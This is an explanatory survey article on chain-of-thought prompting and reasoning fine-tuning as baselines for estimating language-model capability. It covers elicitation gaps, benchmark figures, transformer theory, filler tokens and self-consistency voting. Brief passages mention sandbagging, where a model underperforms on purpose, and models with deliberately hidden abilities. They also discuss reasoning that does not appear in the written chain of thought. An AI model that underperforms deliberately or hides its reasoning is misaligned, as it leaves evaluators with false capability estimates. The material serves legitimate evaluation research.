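# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Reasoning Fine-Tuning as Baselines for Estimating What a Language Model Can Do

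## What a capability estimate is and why the way of asking changes it

A capability estimate is a judgement of what a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can achieve on a task when somebody sets it up well. The usual first steps towards one are chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning fine-tuning. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its working before it answers. Reasoning fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of worked reasoning, so that it writes out its working without being asked. Researchers developed both methods to make models more useful by improving their answers, but people who test models for valuable or dangerous abilities need them too. A model that fails a test when it has to answer at once may pass if it can write out its working first, so a tester who never allowed this could wrongly report that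 the model lacks the ability.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, which is why writing out intermediate steps can change the answer.

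The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make a set of example responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check of the answer decides the reward, as is possible in mathematics and programming, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

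A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning text, before its final answer. The same survey includes two responses to a riddle about something dark in the morning that gets ground and then drowned. A system without reasoning first answered "sugar cube" and then made up a reason why each line of the riddle fit. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

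Testers usually measure models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The most common score, pass@1, is ordinary accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it gets right at least once in k attempts.

### One model, two scores

Consider this expression, in which // means "divide and round down to a whole number":

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68)))

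The problem comes from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt generated 3,000 problems like it and told models to reply with only the number. To give this kind of reply, called a direct answer, the model has to get from the expression to 2034 without writing anything down.

Writing out the steps divides the same problem into easier ones. −35 × 23 is −805. Dividing by 30 gives −26.83, which rounds down to −27 (rounding to −26 would make the final answer wrong). −27 × −68 is 1836, and −65 − 1836 is −1901. The left-hand bracket is 133, and 133 + 1901 is 2034. The model can use each written result when the next step needs it.

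Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, got about 46% of these expressions right when answering directly. Greenblatt's other test set shows the effect of reasoning more clearly. It has 907 mostly easy competition problems, around two thirds of them from an American contest for middle-school pupils. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them when answering directly and 90.6% when it could first reason for up to 12,000 tokens, with the same weights and the same problems. (Greenblatt thinks that more than 2% of the answer key may be wrong, so some of the remaining misses are probably errors in the key.) The direct-answer score also depends on the prompt. It rose to 51.2% when the prompt stated each problem five times, still with no written reasoning.

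### Capability, default behaviour and elicitation

Both numbers are accurate. The 45.2% measures how Opus 4.5 performs when told to answer immediately, which is a poor estimate of its capability. Capability also differs from default behaviour, which is what a model does when a user types in a question and changes no settings. For example, a model may be able to check its work but seldom do it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes "skills" from "propensities", while conceding that the line is hard to draw precisely.

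Elicitation means using prompting, tools, sampling or light training to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques for this in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several responses and keeping the best. Testers can also place the model inside a scaffold, a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it chooses.

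A little notation makes the relation exact. Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation method e. The capability of the model is then

C(m) = the largest value of S(m, e) over all admissible methods e,

and the elicitation gap of a given method is C(m) − S(m, e). For direct answers on the competition problems the gap is at least 90.6 − 45.2 = 45.4 percentage points. "At least", because nobody has tried every method, and the part of the gap that remains after the best known method is invisible until somebody finds a better one. The word "admissible" also hides a judgement. With enough training on chemistry, a model that knew none would learn some, and it would be odd to say that the training had merely brought it out. This is why the definition of elicitation stops at light training, though where "light" ends is open to argument.

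Large gaps also occur outside school mathematics. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older case from a security benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. After another team built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

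Two years later, the same is true of the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle environments that a model has to work out as it goes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gave the model's score as 99.9%. In a post reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores, 63% and, with a new "provider adapter harness", 99%. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the 62.7% came from the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, so a higher effort setting cannot explain the difference. Chain of thought can change a score a great deal, but it is one of several factors that affect it.

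### Why a success counts for more than a failure

C(m) is the largest of all the scores, so any single score is a lower bound on it. Barnett and Thiergart base their argument on this point. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failure alone is not strong evidence that the ability is missing.

A correct answer is better evidence that a model has an ability than a wrong answer is that it lacks one, because a wrong answer has more possible causes. A model that could not do arithmetic would almost never produce the correct answer, 2034, by accident. A model that can do arithmetic might still miss it for any of several reasons: it had no room to work through the problem, it reached its token budget (the limit on how much it may write), it declined the request, it gave the answer in a form that the grading program could not read, or it underperformed on purpose, which researchers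 call sandbagging. In Greenblatt's figures, Opus 4.5 missed 54.8% of the competition problems when answering directly and only 9.4% with reasoning. Even if it missed all of that 9.4% when answering directly too, about 83% of its direct-answer misses were on problems it could solve.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper that tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that researchers have brought out latent abilities long after the models were released.

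A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have memorized it or guessed it. If a benchmark's questions and solutions were in the training data, a problem called contamination, the model may be reciting. Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% by direct answer on three well-known sources of competition problems and did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones, a pattern produced by memory rather than calculation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If ten attempts are allowed and any success counts, the probability rises to 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A correct answer is strong evidence of capability when the problem is new to the model and the answer is hard to guess, but only for problems of that sort. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standard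 set of cybersecurity questions predicts about 60% on further questions from the same set, whereas real attacks are not drawn from any set.

Researchers disagree about whether testing can ever show that a model is unable to do something. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on some measure of risk for particular models in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot produce upper bounds, because there is no principled way to test whether elicitation has reached the best possible performance.

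The two positions are closer than they look, because a failure is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, and better attempts make it stronger evidence. Suppose that a method would bring out the ability with probability p if the model had it, and would never produce a false success. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − p. If the odds were even beforehand, a failure with p = 0.5 leaves a one-in-three chance that the model has the ability, and a failure with p = 0.9 leaves a one-in-eleven chance. Barnett and Thiergart object, in effect, that nobody knows p, especially for an ability that no model has shown before. That seems right, and it rules out confident claims about everything a model might ever do. But it still allows the narrower claim that Redwood's definition requires, about named models in a named setting. Barnett and Thiergart themselves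 accept that when the worry is human misuse, testers only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers, though they doubt that current testing meets even this standard.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Both methods often appear in the literature as "baselines", and the word has two senses which are easy to run together.

In experimental work, a baseline is the result that a new method has to beat. Suppose someone builds a scaffold that scores 92% with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. That is double the score from direct answers but only 1.4 points above the score from ordinary written reasoning, a difference that may be noise. Readers need the comparison with written reasoning to judge whether the scaffold was worth building.

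A badly chosen baseline can make a negligible gain look impressive. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and its score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the 7.9% came from running the model in its long-form "thinking" mode, which Qwen ships turned off. In that mode, the unedited model repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. An independent re-run with the mode off and the same token budget gave the unedited model 44–52%. The edit cured most of the looping but gave roughly no gain in mathematical performance over the model's default setting.

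In risk assessment, "baseline" more often means the minimum effort testers should make before anyone believes a low score. This minimum helps avoid underestimating the model and doesn't require comparison with another method. Anyone who reported 45% as the limit of Opus 4.5 on easy competition problems would have skipped it. AISI's checklist calls for both an "appropriate baseline" in the design of an experiment and for testers to exhaust prompt techniques, including chain of thought, before they draw conclusions.

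An elicitation baseline is a standard, easy method that testers apply before they count a score as an estimate of capability. It has to serve in both senses, and written reasoning is well suited to that. Written reasoning takes a sentence in the prompt and some extra tokens. It needs no tools and no knowledge of the task, unlike the scaffold that GPT-4 Turbo needed to find memory bugs. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls prompting for a chain of thought the "de facto method" of eliciting reasoning. The gains can be very large, though the paper found large ones mainly in mathematics and logic.

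Reasoning fine-tuning is more demanding than prompting because it requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, but it can need little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work that produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model under test, so a higher score afterwards needs more care to interpret.

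Many current models have already had reasoning training when testers receive them. For these models, the minimum effort in testing partly means choosing whether to turn on the reasoning mode and how many tokens it may use. The longest reasoning doesn't always give the best score. In the Qwen case, the small model looped, so the shorter mode was the sound baseline, and finding this out required running both modes.

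## How step-by-step prompting produces better answers

Step-by-step prompting does not change a model's weights, so any gain in score comes from the text the model writes between the question and the answer, and from how the tester converts that text into a score.

### From prompt to score

The tester writes a prompt that leads the model to reason before it answers. The model writes out its reasoning and then, ideally, an answer. A program finds that answer in the text and compares it with the correct one.

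Picking the final answer out of a step-by-step response can be difficult. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran the model twice on each question. The first prompt contained the question and the words "Let's think step by step". The second prompt added the model's response and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. Their program took the first number in the completion, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

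The closing phrase alone can create or remove an apparent gain. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. With a closing phrase adapted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% without written reasoning and 54.8% with it. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without and 52.3% with. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% score was probably due to replies that the scoring program could not read as yes or no. The phrase mattered much less on arithmetic problems.

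### Worked examples and a bare instruction

Step-by-step prompting began with worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) started from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt opens with a few sample questions and their answers, and changed only the sample answers. In one sample question, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary answer is "The answer is 11." The new answer first states that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and put them in front of every question on four of their five mathematics benchmarks. The model then tended to write out similar steps before giving its own answer.

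The best-known results are on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The prompts in both columns below included sample questions with answers, but only the prompts in the second column showed reasoning in the answers.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
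| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised large models' scores a great deal but slightly lowered those of small models. Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. They put the threshold for improvement at roughly 100 billion parameters, though PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion. This threshold describes the models of 2022 and is not permanent. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has under a billion parameters, solved around half of its competition problems when it did not loop.

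Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains of reasoning from Google's LaMDA. Of the 50 that ended in a right answer, all but one or two were sound, and 46% of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer were almost right, with a slip in calculation or one missing step. The wording of the examples in the prompt also affected scores, more on some tasks than others. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% when it answered directly. Two authors could not write examples that got models to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly. Wei and colleagues called the score from standard prompting a lower bound on what a model can do, and the score from any one author's examples is a lower bound too.

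Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples. They added only "Let's think step by step" to each question, using a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems that still take several steps. For comparison, prompts with eight examples reached only 15.6% on GSM8K when the examples lacked reasoning and 48.7% when they included it. So most of the improvement came from the written reasoning, and the examples added a smaller amount. The instruction did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions, an early sign that the gain depends heavily on the type of task.

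### A sum over reasoning texts

Write q for the question, r for a reasoning text and a for an answer. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability that it gives answer a is

p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) p(a | q, r),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write. The first factor is the probability that the model writes this particular text. The second is the probability that it then gives answer a. A direct answer is the case in which the only possible r is the empty text.

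Suppose that 70% of the chains a model would write for a problem are sound, and that a sound chain leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. The model is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If only 20% of its chains were sound, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. If the model would be right 45% of the time when answering directly, writing out its reasoning would help in the first case and hurt in the second. This is roughly what happened in 2022, when step-by-step prompting helped large models and hurt small ones.

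The second factor, p(a | q, r), also matters. If it were the same for every r, the model's written reasoning would have no effect on its answer, however good the reasoning was.

### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model; Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94. At each token, every layer processes the output of the layer below for that token and earlier ones. The model can do a huge number of operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. A longer question increases the number of parallel operations but doesn't raise this limit.

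Writing tokens lets a model get around the limit that its fixed number of layers places on serial computation. Each token is fed back into the first layer, so a result that took all the layers to compute becomes an input for the next pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. The number of serial operations cannot exceed a constant without written steps, but it can grow in proportion to T when the model writes T steps.

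Greenblatt's arithmetic expression, worked through earlier, contains five operations that each need the result of the one before. Opus 4.5 often gets such expressions right without writing out any steps, so its layers can evidently carry out several dependent steps in a row, though they are less able to carry out ten or fifty.

Li and colleagues tested the account on small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the input is a series of shuffles of five objects, and the model must work out the final arrangement. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut that a shallow network could use. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. When the models wrote the arrangement after each shuffle, they solved the task.

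Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, which might have explained the result. The experiment therefore included a third condition, in which models had the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but could not read them back in when answering. These models also failed at shuffles, which suggests that feeding the results back in made the difference on this serial task. On adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can split into parts and do in parallel, shallow models in the same condition did well at moderate lengths.

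### What the proofs establish

Theorists have made the argument exact by asking which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in principle as the question gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how the answer depends on the number of steps the model may write for a question of length n.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
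|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the shuffles, and nothing beyond the "context-sensitive" languages |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

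A few steps therefore add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. The benefit is large when the number of steps grows with the length of the question. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the theory, states that with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

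Li and colleagues prove a related result about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their proof, each token the transformer writes is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, the model looks up which gate comes next, uses attention (the mechanism by which one position reads from others) to fetch that gate's two inputs from the text so far, and computes the output.

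These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The limits on direct answers also rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory, such as that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹. Both papers also analyze idealized versions of real models. For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention, a slightly unusual normalization step, and numerical precision that grows slowly with length. Li and colleagues keep precision constant, but allow a different transformer for each question length and store the circuit's wiring in the part of the model that encodes position.

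Benchmark questions also have a fixed and usually short length, so theorems about growing inputs don't rule out that a model with 94 layers could answer all of GSM8K directly. The proofs show why written steps can help and on which kinds of problem they should help most, but how many points the steps add on a given test has to be measured.

### Would any extra tokens do?

A chain of thought gives the model more text to process before it answers, and perhaps the content of that text doesn't matter. If so, a row of dots should improve answers as much as written reasoning does.

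In experiments from 2022 and 2023, extra tokens without written reasoning did not improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA to write dots in place of its reasoning, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% for a chain of thought. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, so having relevant material in the prompt examples did not explain the benefit either. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight multiple-choice benchmarks and fell slightly on two.

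The serial account predicts most of this, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. But each dot does give the layers another position to work at, which adds room for parallel computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can learn to use this room. They trained a tiny four-layer transformer to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero (digit by digit, ignoring carries). It reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but failed on the longer lists without them. Dots help with this task because different positions can check different pairs at the same time.

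The model learned to use dots only after training on chains of thought that split the task into independent pieces. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not work. Even with polynomially many dots, a transformer stays inside TC⁰, so dots cannot replace written steps on problems like the shuffles.

Newer models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Opus 4.5 answered directly after a prompt that counted from 1 to 300. This raised accuracy on the competition problems by 5.8 points, about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. A passage of lorem ipsum did about as well as the numbers.

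Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or repeated problems. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not improve on generated arithmetic. On the same set, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times.

Some gains are much larger. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave open models short systems of equations in which each variable depends on the last. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The task matters, since Greenblatt found no significant change for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic (16.7% to 18.0%).

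Brauer and colleagues also examined where the model computed its answer, using the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal state at a given layer into the token it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, the values of the successive variables appeared at the answer position, earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread out over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that filler gives the model's usual single pass more space, while a chain of thought replaces that pass with many.

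To test whether the model was using what it computed at the dots, the team copied its internal states at the dots from one problem into another. In a task where the model had to add a number to a remembered fact, this moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens on the second problem.

Hidden calculation does not explain all of the gain from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models with 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 points, still short of ordinary written reasoning. The effect of each kind of filler varied by model and task. With Qwen3-235B, every kind helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication with no examples in the prompt, the gain persisted even when the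 filler positions were blocked from accessing anything before them. A model cannot work on a question at positions that have no access to it, so this part of the gain must have another cause, perhaps a shift in how the model distributes its attention.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) provides similar evidence, reporting gains of up to 12.4 points from filler on multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge. Smaller models generally gained the most, and from almost any token. This is nearly the opposite of Greenblatt's finding that filler helps stronger models. The small models' gains could come from a change in how they respond to the prompt's format, without any extra reasoning.

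Extra tokens alone account for a small part of the benefit of a chain of thought on the competition problems and a larger part on some artificial tasks. Even a list of numbers in the prompt can change a direct-answer score, so a tester who reports such a score has to include the whole prompt.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

If the content of the reasoning matters, then spoiling it should do damage. Researchers have spoiled it in two places, with very different results.

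The worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt seem mainly to show the model what form its output should take. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers made the reasoning in every example invalid, changing it so drastically that little of use remained. According to *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), earlier work found that making the examples invalid had little effect. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid examples with stronger models. ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, hardly different from their scores with valid examples. The success of the prompt "Let's think step by step", which contains no example of reasoning, is consistent with this.

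Lanham and colleagues cut the model's own chain of thought short after every sentence and asked for the answer at that point. Removing reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a similar third set.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered reasoning even though the correct number was still in the question. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit does not seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words.

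Reasoning did not always help on the tasks where the answer depended on it most. AQuA ranked first on dependence and also gained the most, about 15 points. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service examination, ranked second on dependence but gained one point. This can happen because dependence concerns the second factor in the sum over reasoning texts, p(a | q, r). A model whose answer follows its reasoning faithfully will still do badly if the first factor favours poor reasoning.

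Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model's answer depends on its reasoning either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for correct final answers. They then cut off the chains of thought at every token and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability after the full chain. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the difference was close to zero on 18 of the 40 tasks, which means that on those tasks the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to reason.

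On tasks where the model's answers depended little on its reasoning, and the reasoning was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Dependence did reliably increase on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were tested on artificial puzzles, so frontier models may well differ. Still, a long chain of thought is poor evidence that the reasoning improved the score. Running the direct-answer condition as well would show whether it did.

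### Voting over several chains

A single chain is only one of many the model could write, and it may happen to reach a wrong answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The 56.5% came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and so produces only one chain.

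The method follows from the formula. If the software samples a chain and then an answer, each answer appears with probability p(a | q), so its share of the votes estimates that probability. The vote selects the answer that the model reaches most often across all its chains. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to the text, and got 74.1%. The model had assigned similar probabilities to good and bad chains, so the weights added almost no information.

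Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each chain is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With five votes, the majority is right if three, four or five chains are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If each chain is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of five independent chains is right about 68% of the time, and a vote of 41 is right about 90% of the time. If each chain is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to about 32% and 10%. Voting makes the model's answers more consistent, which lowers accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong.

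The 60% in this example has to be the accuracy on one question, because a benchmark average can combine questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, it averages 50%. After five votes it still averages 50%, because the gains on the first half and the losses on the second cancel out.

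Voting does better than this in practice because most questions have more than two possible answers. A right answer that appears in 40% of the chains will usually win if the other 60% are spread over a dozen different mistakes. Wang and colleagues expected sound reasoning to converge on the same answer and errors to scatter, and their results for weak models support this. With voting, an early version of OpenAI's Codex rose from 14.6% to 23.4% on GSM8K, although most of its chains were wrong. Voting can fail when a question has one tempting mistake, because the errors then converge too.

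Voting selects one answer, whereas pass@k gives credit if any attempt succeeds. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as a number or an option letter. Two correct programs or two good plans will rarely be identical, so for those tasks the tester needs a way to decide which answers agree before counting votes.

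## Which tasks gain from written reasoning, and by how much

If written steps help by adding serial computation, they should help most on problems where each operation depends on the previous result. Gains measured on models up to 2024 mostly fit this prediction. Newer models are harder to compare because they write out their reasoning by default and have become much better at answering without it.

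### Gains in the 2024 literature

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. They found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers and sorted them by type of task.

| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
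| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

The last row shows a rise from 56.1% to 56.8%, which Sprague and colleagues do not count as a success. A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" defines a problem as symbolic if a natural and generally accepted formal system exists for it. For example, 12 × 4 is symbolic, but a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day is not, because it has no such system. Some problems fall in between. In MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the murderer is whoever had motive, means and opportunity, which is a formal rule, but the model needs common sense to work out from the story who had a motive.

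Averages over published papers mix different models and prompts, so the team also ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The direct-answer prompt told the model to answer immediately, and the team checked that the answer came early in the output. Written reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on the word problems of GSM8K and up to 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gains were moderate on the murder mysteries. On tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the two prompts produced similar scores. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks gained.

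Outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, results were about the same on average with and without written reasoning, but there were some real gains. Of 182 pairings of a model with a dataset, 59 showed a statistically significant improvement under a strict threshold. But 26 of the 59 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU Pro, where the gain came mainly from questions involving mathematics. Another 16 were on MuSR and StrategyQA, which were designed to require several steps of reasoning.

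Most of the unusually large gains elsewhere in the literature were also on tasks that involve some symbolic work. One spatial task, for example, requires the model to count steps in each direction. This explanation risks being circular, because almost any task that gains can be called partly symbolic afterwards. A few tasks with large gains could not be described as symbolic even then, including one in which models state how confident they are.

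### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by dividing the MMLU questions according to whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions in the equals-sign group accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate as using a chain of thought, and the team found no other feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

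The equals sign is still an imperfect marker, because it may appear only in the response. In that case it shows that the model did a calculation, but a tester sees it only after running the chain-of-thought condition and so can't use it to decide in advance which questions to skip.

The overall gain on a mixed test can hide a large gain on one kind of question. Suppose a tenth of the questions on a biology test involve calculation, and written reasoning adds 30 points on those and nothing on the others. The test average rises by 3 points, and a tester who saw only the average might conclude that reasoning barely matters in biology.

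### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a word problem takes two stages, planning and execution. In one example, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning turns the story into the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and execution solves it to get n = 40. A chain of thought could help with either stage, so Sprague and colleagues separated them.

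They had models write the plan in a formal language, using a Python program for mathematics or statements in first-order logic for logic puzzles. They then compared three ways of finishing the problem. The model could answer directly from its plan or work through the plan in writing, or a conventional program (a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover) could execute the plan. They used the usual direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts as baselines.

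On many of the datasets, models that had a plan and then answered directly got only a small part of the gain. To do well, they also had to write out the steps as they carried out the plan, above all on the datasets with the most arithmetic. This fits the serial account well, since carrying out a plan means using the result of one step in the next.

In most settings, having a conventional solver carry out the model's plan worked better than chain of thought, which Sprague and colleagues call "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers". So even on the tasks where written reasoning helps most, a chain-of-thought score can fall well short of the model's capability, and testing with tools may reveal much more of it. The solver's advantage depends on the model writing a plan the solver can read. When the model didn't, the researchers guessed at random on multiple-choice questions and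 marked the answer wrong on others.

Planning also added little to longer written responses. On BiGGen Bench, where another model grades free-form answers, the team asked models to plan each response first and showed the grader only the finished text. Scores improved slightly, although the benchmark includes the kind of mathematics questions that gained elsewhere. Apart from this, the experiments did not cover long plans with many actions, so they provide little evidence of how much written reasoning helps an AI agent on an extended task.

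### When the model reasons anyway

By 2024, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 tended to write out steps when given a reasoning problem, even without the prompt "Let's think step by step." A tester who wanted a direct answer had to ask for one.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) measured how much chain-of-thought prompting still helps. The study gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, running each question 25 times per condition. For models without reasoning training, asking for a chain of thought modestly raised average accuracy but made answers more variable. It helped most when the model did not already work step by step. Reasoning models gained only marginally from the prompt and took 20–80% longer to respond.

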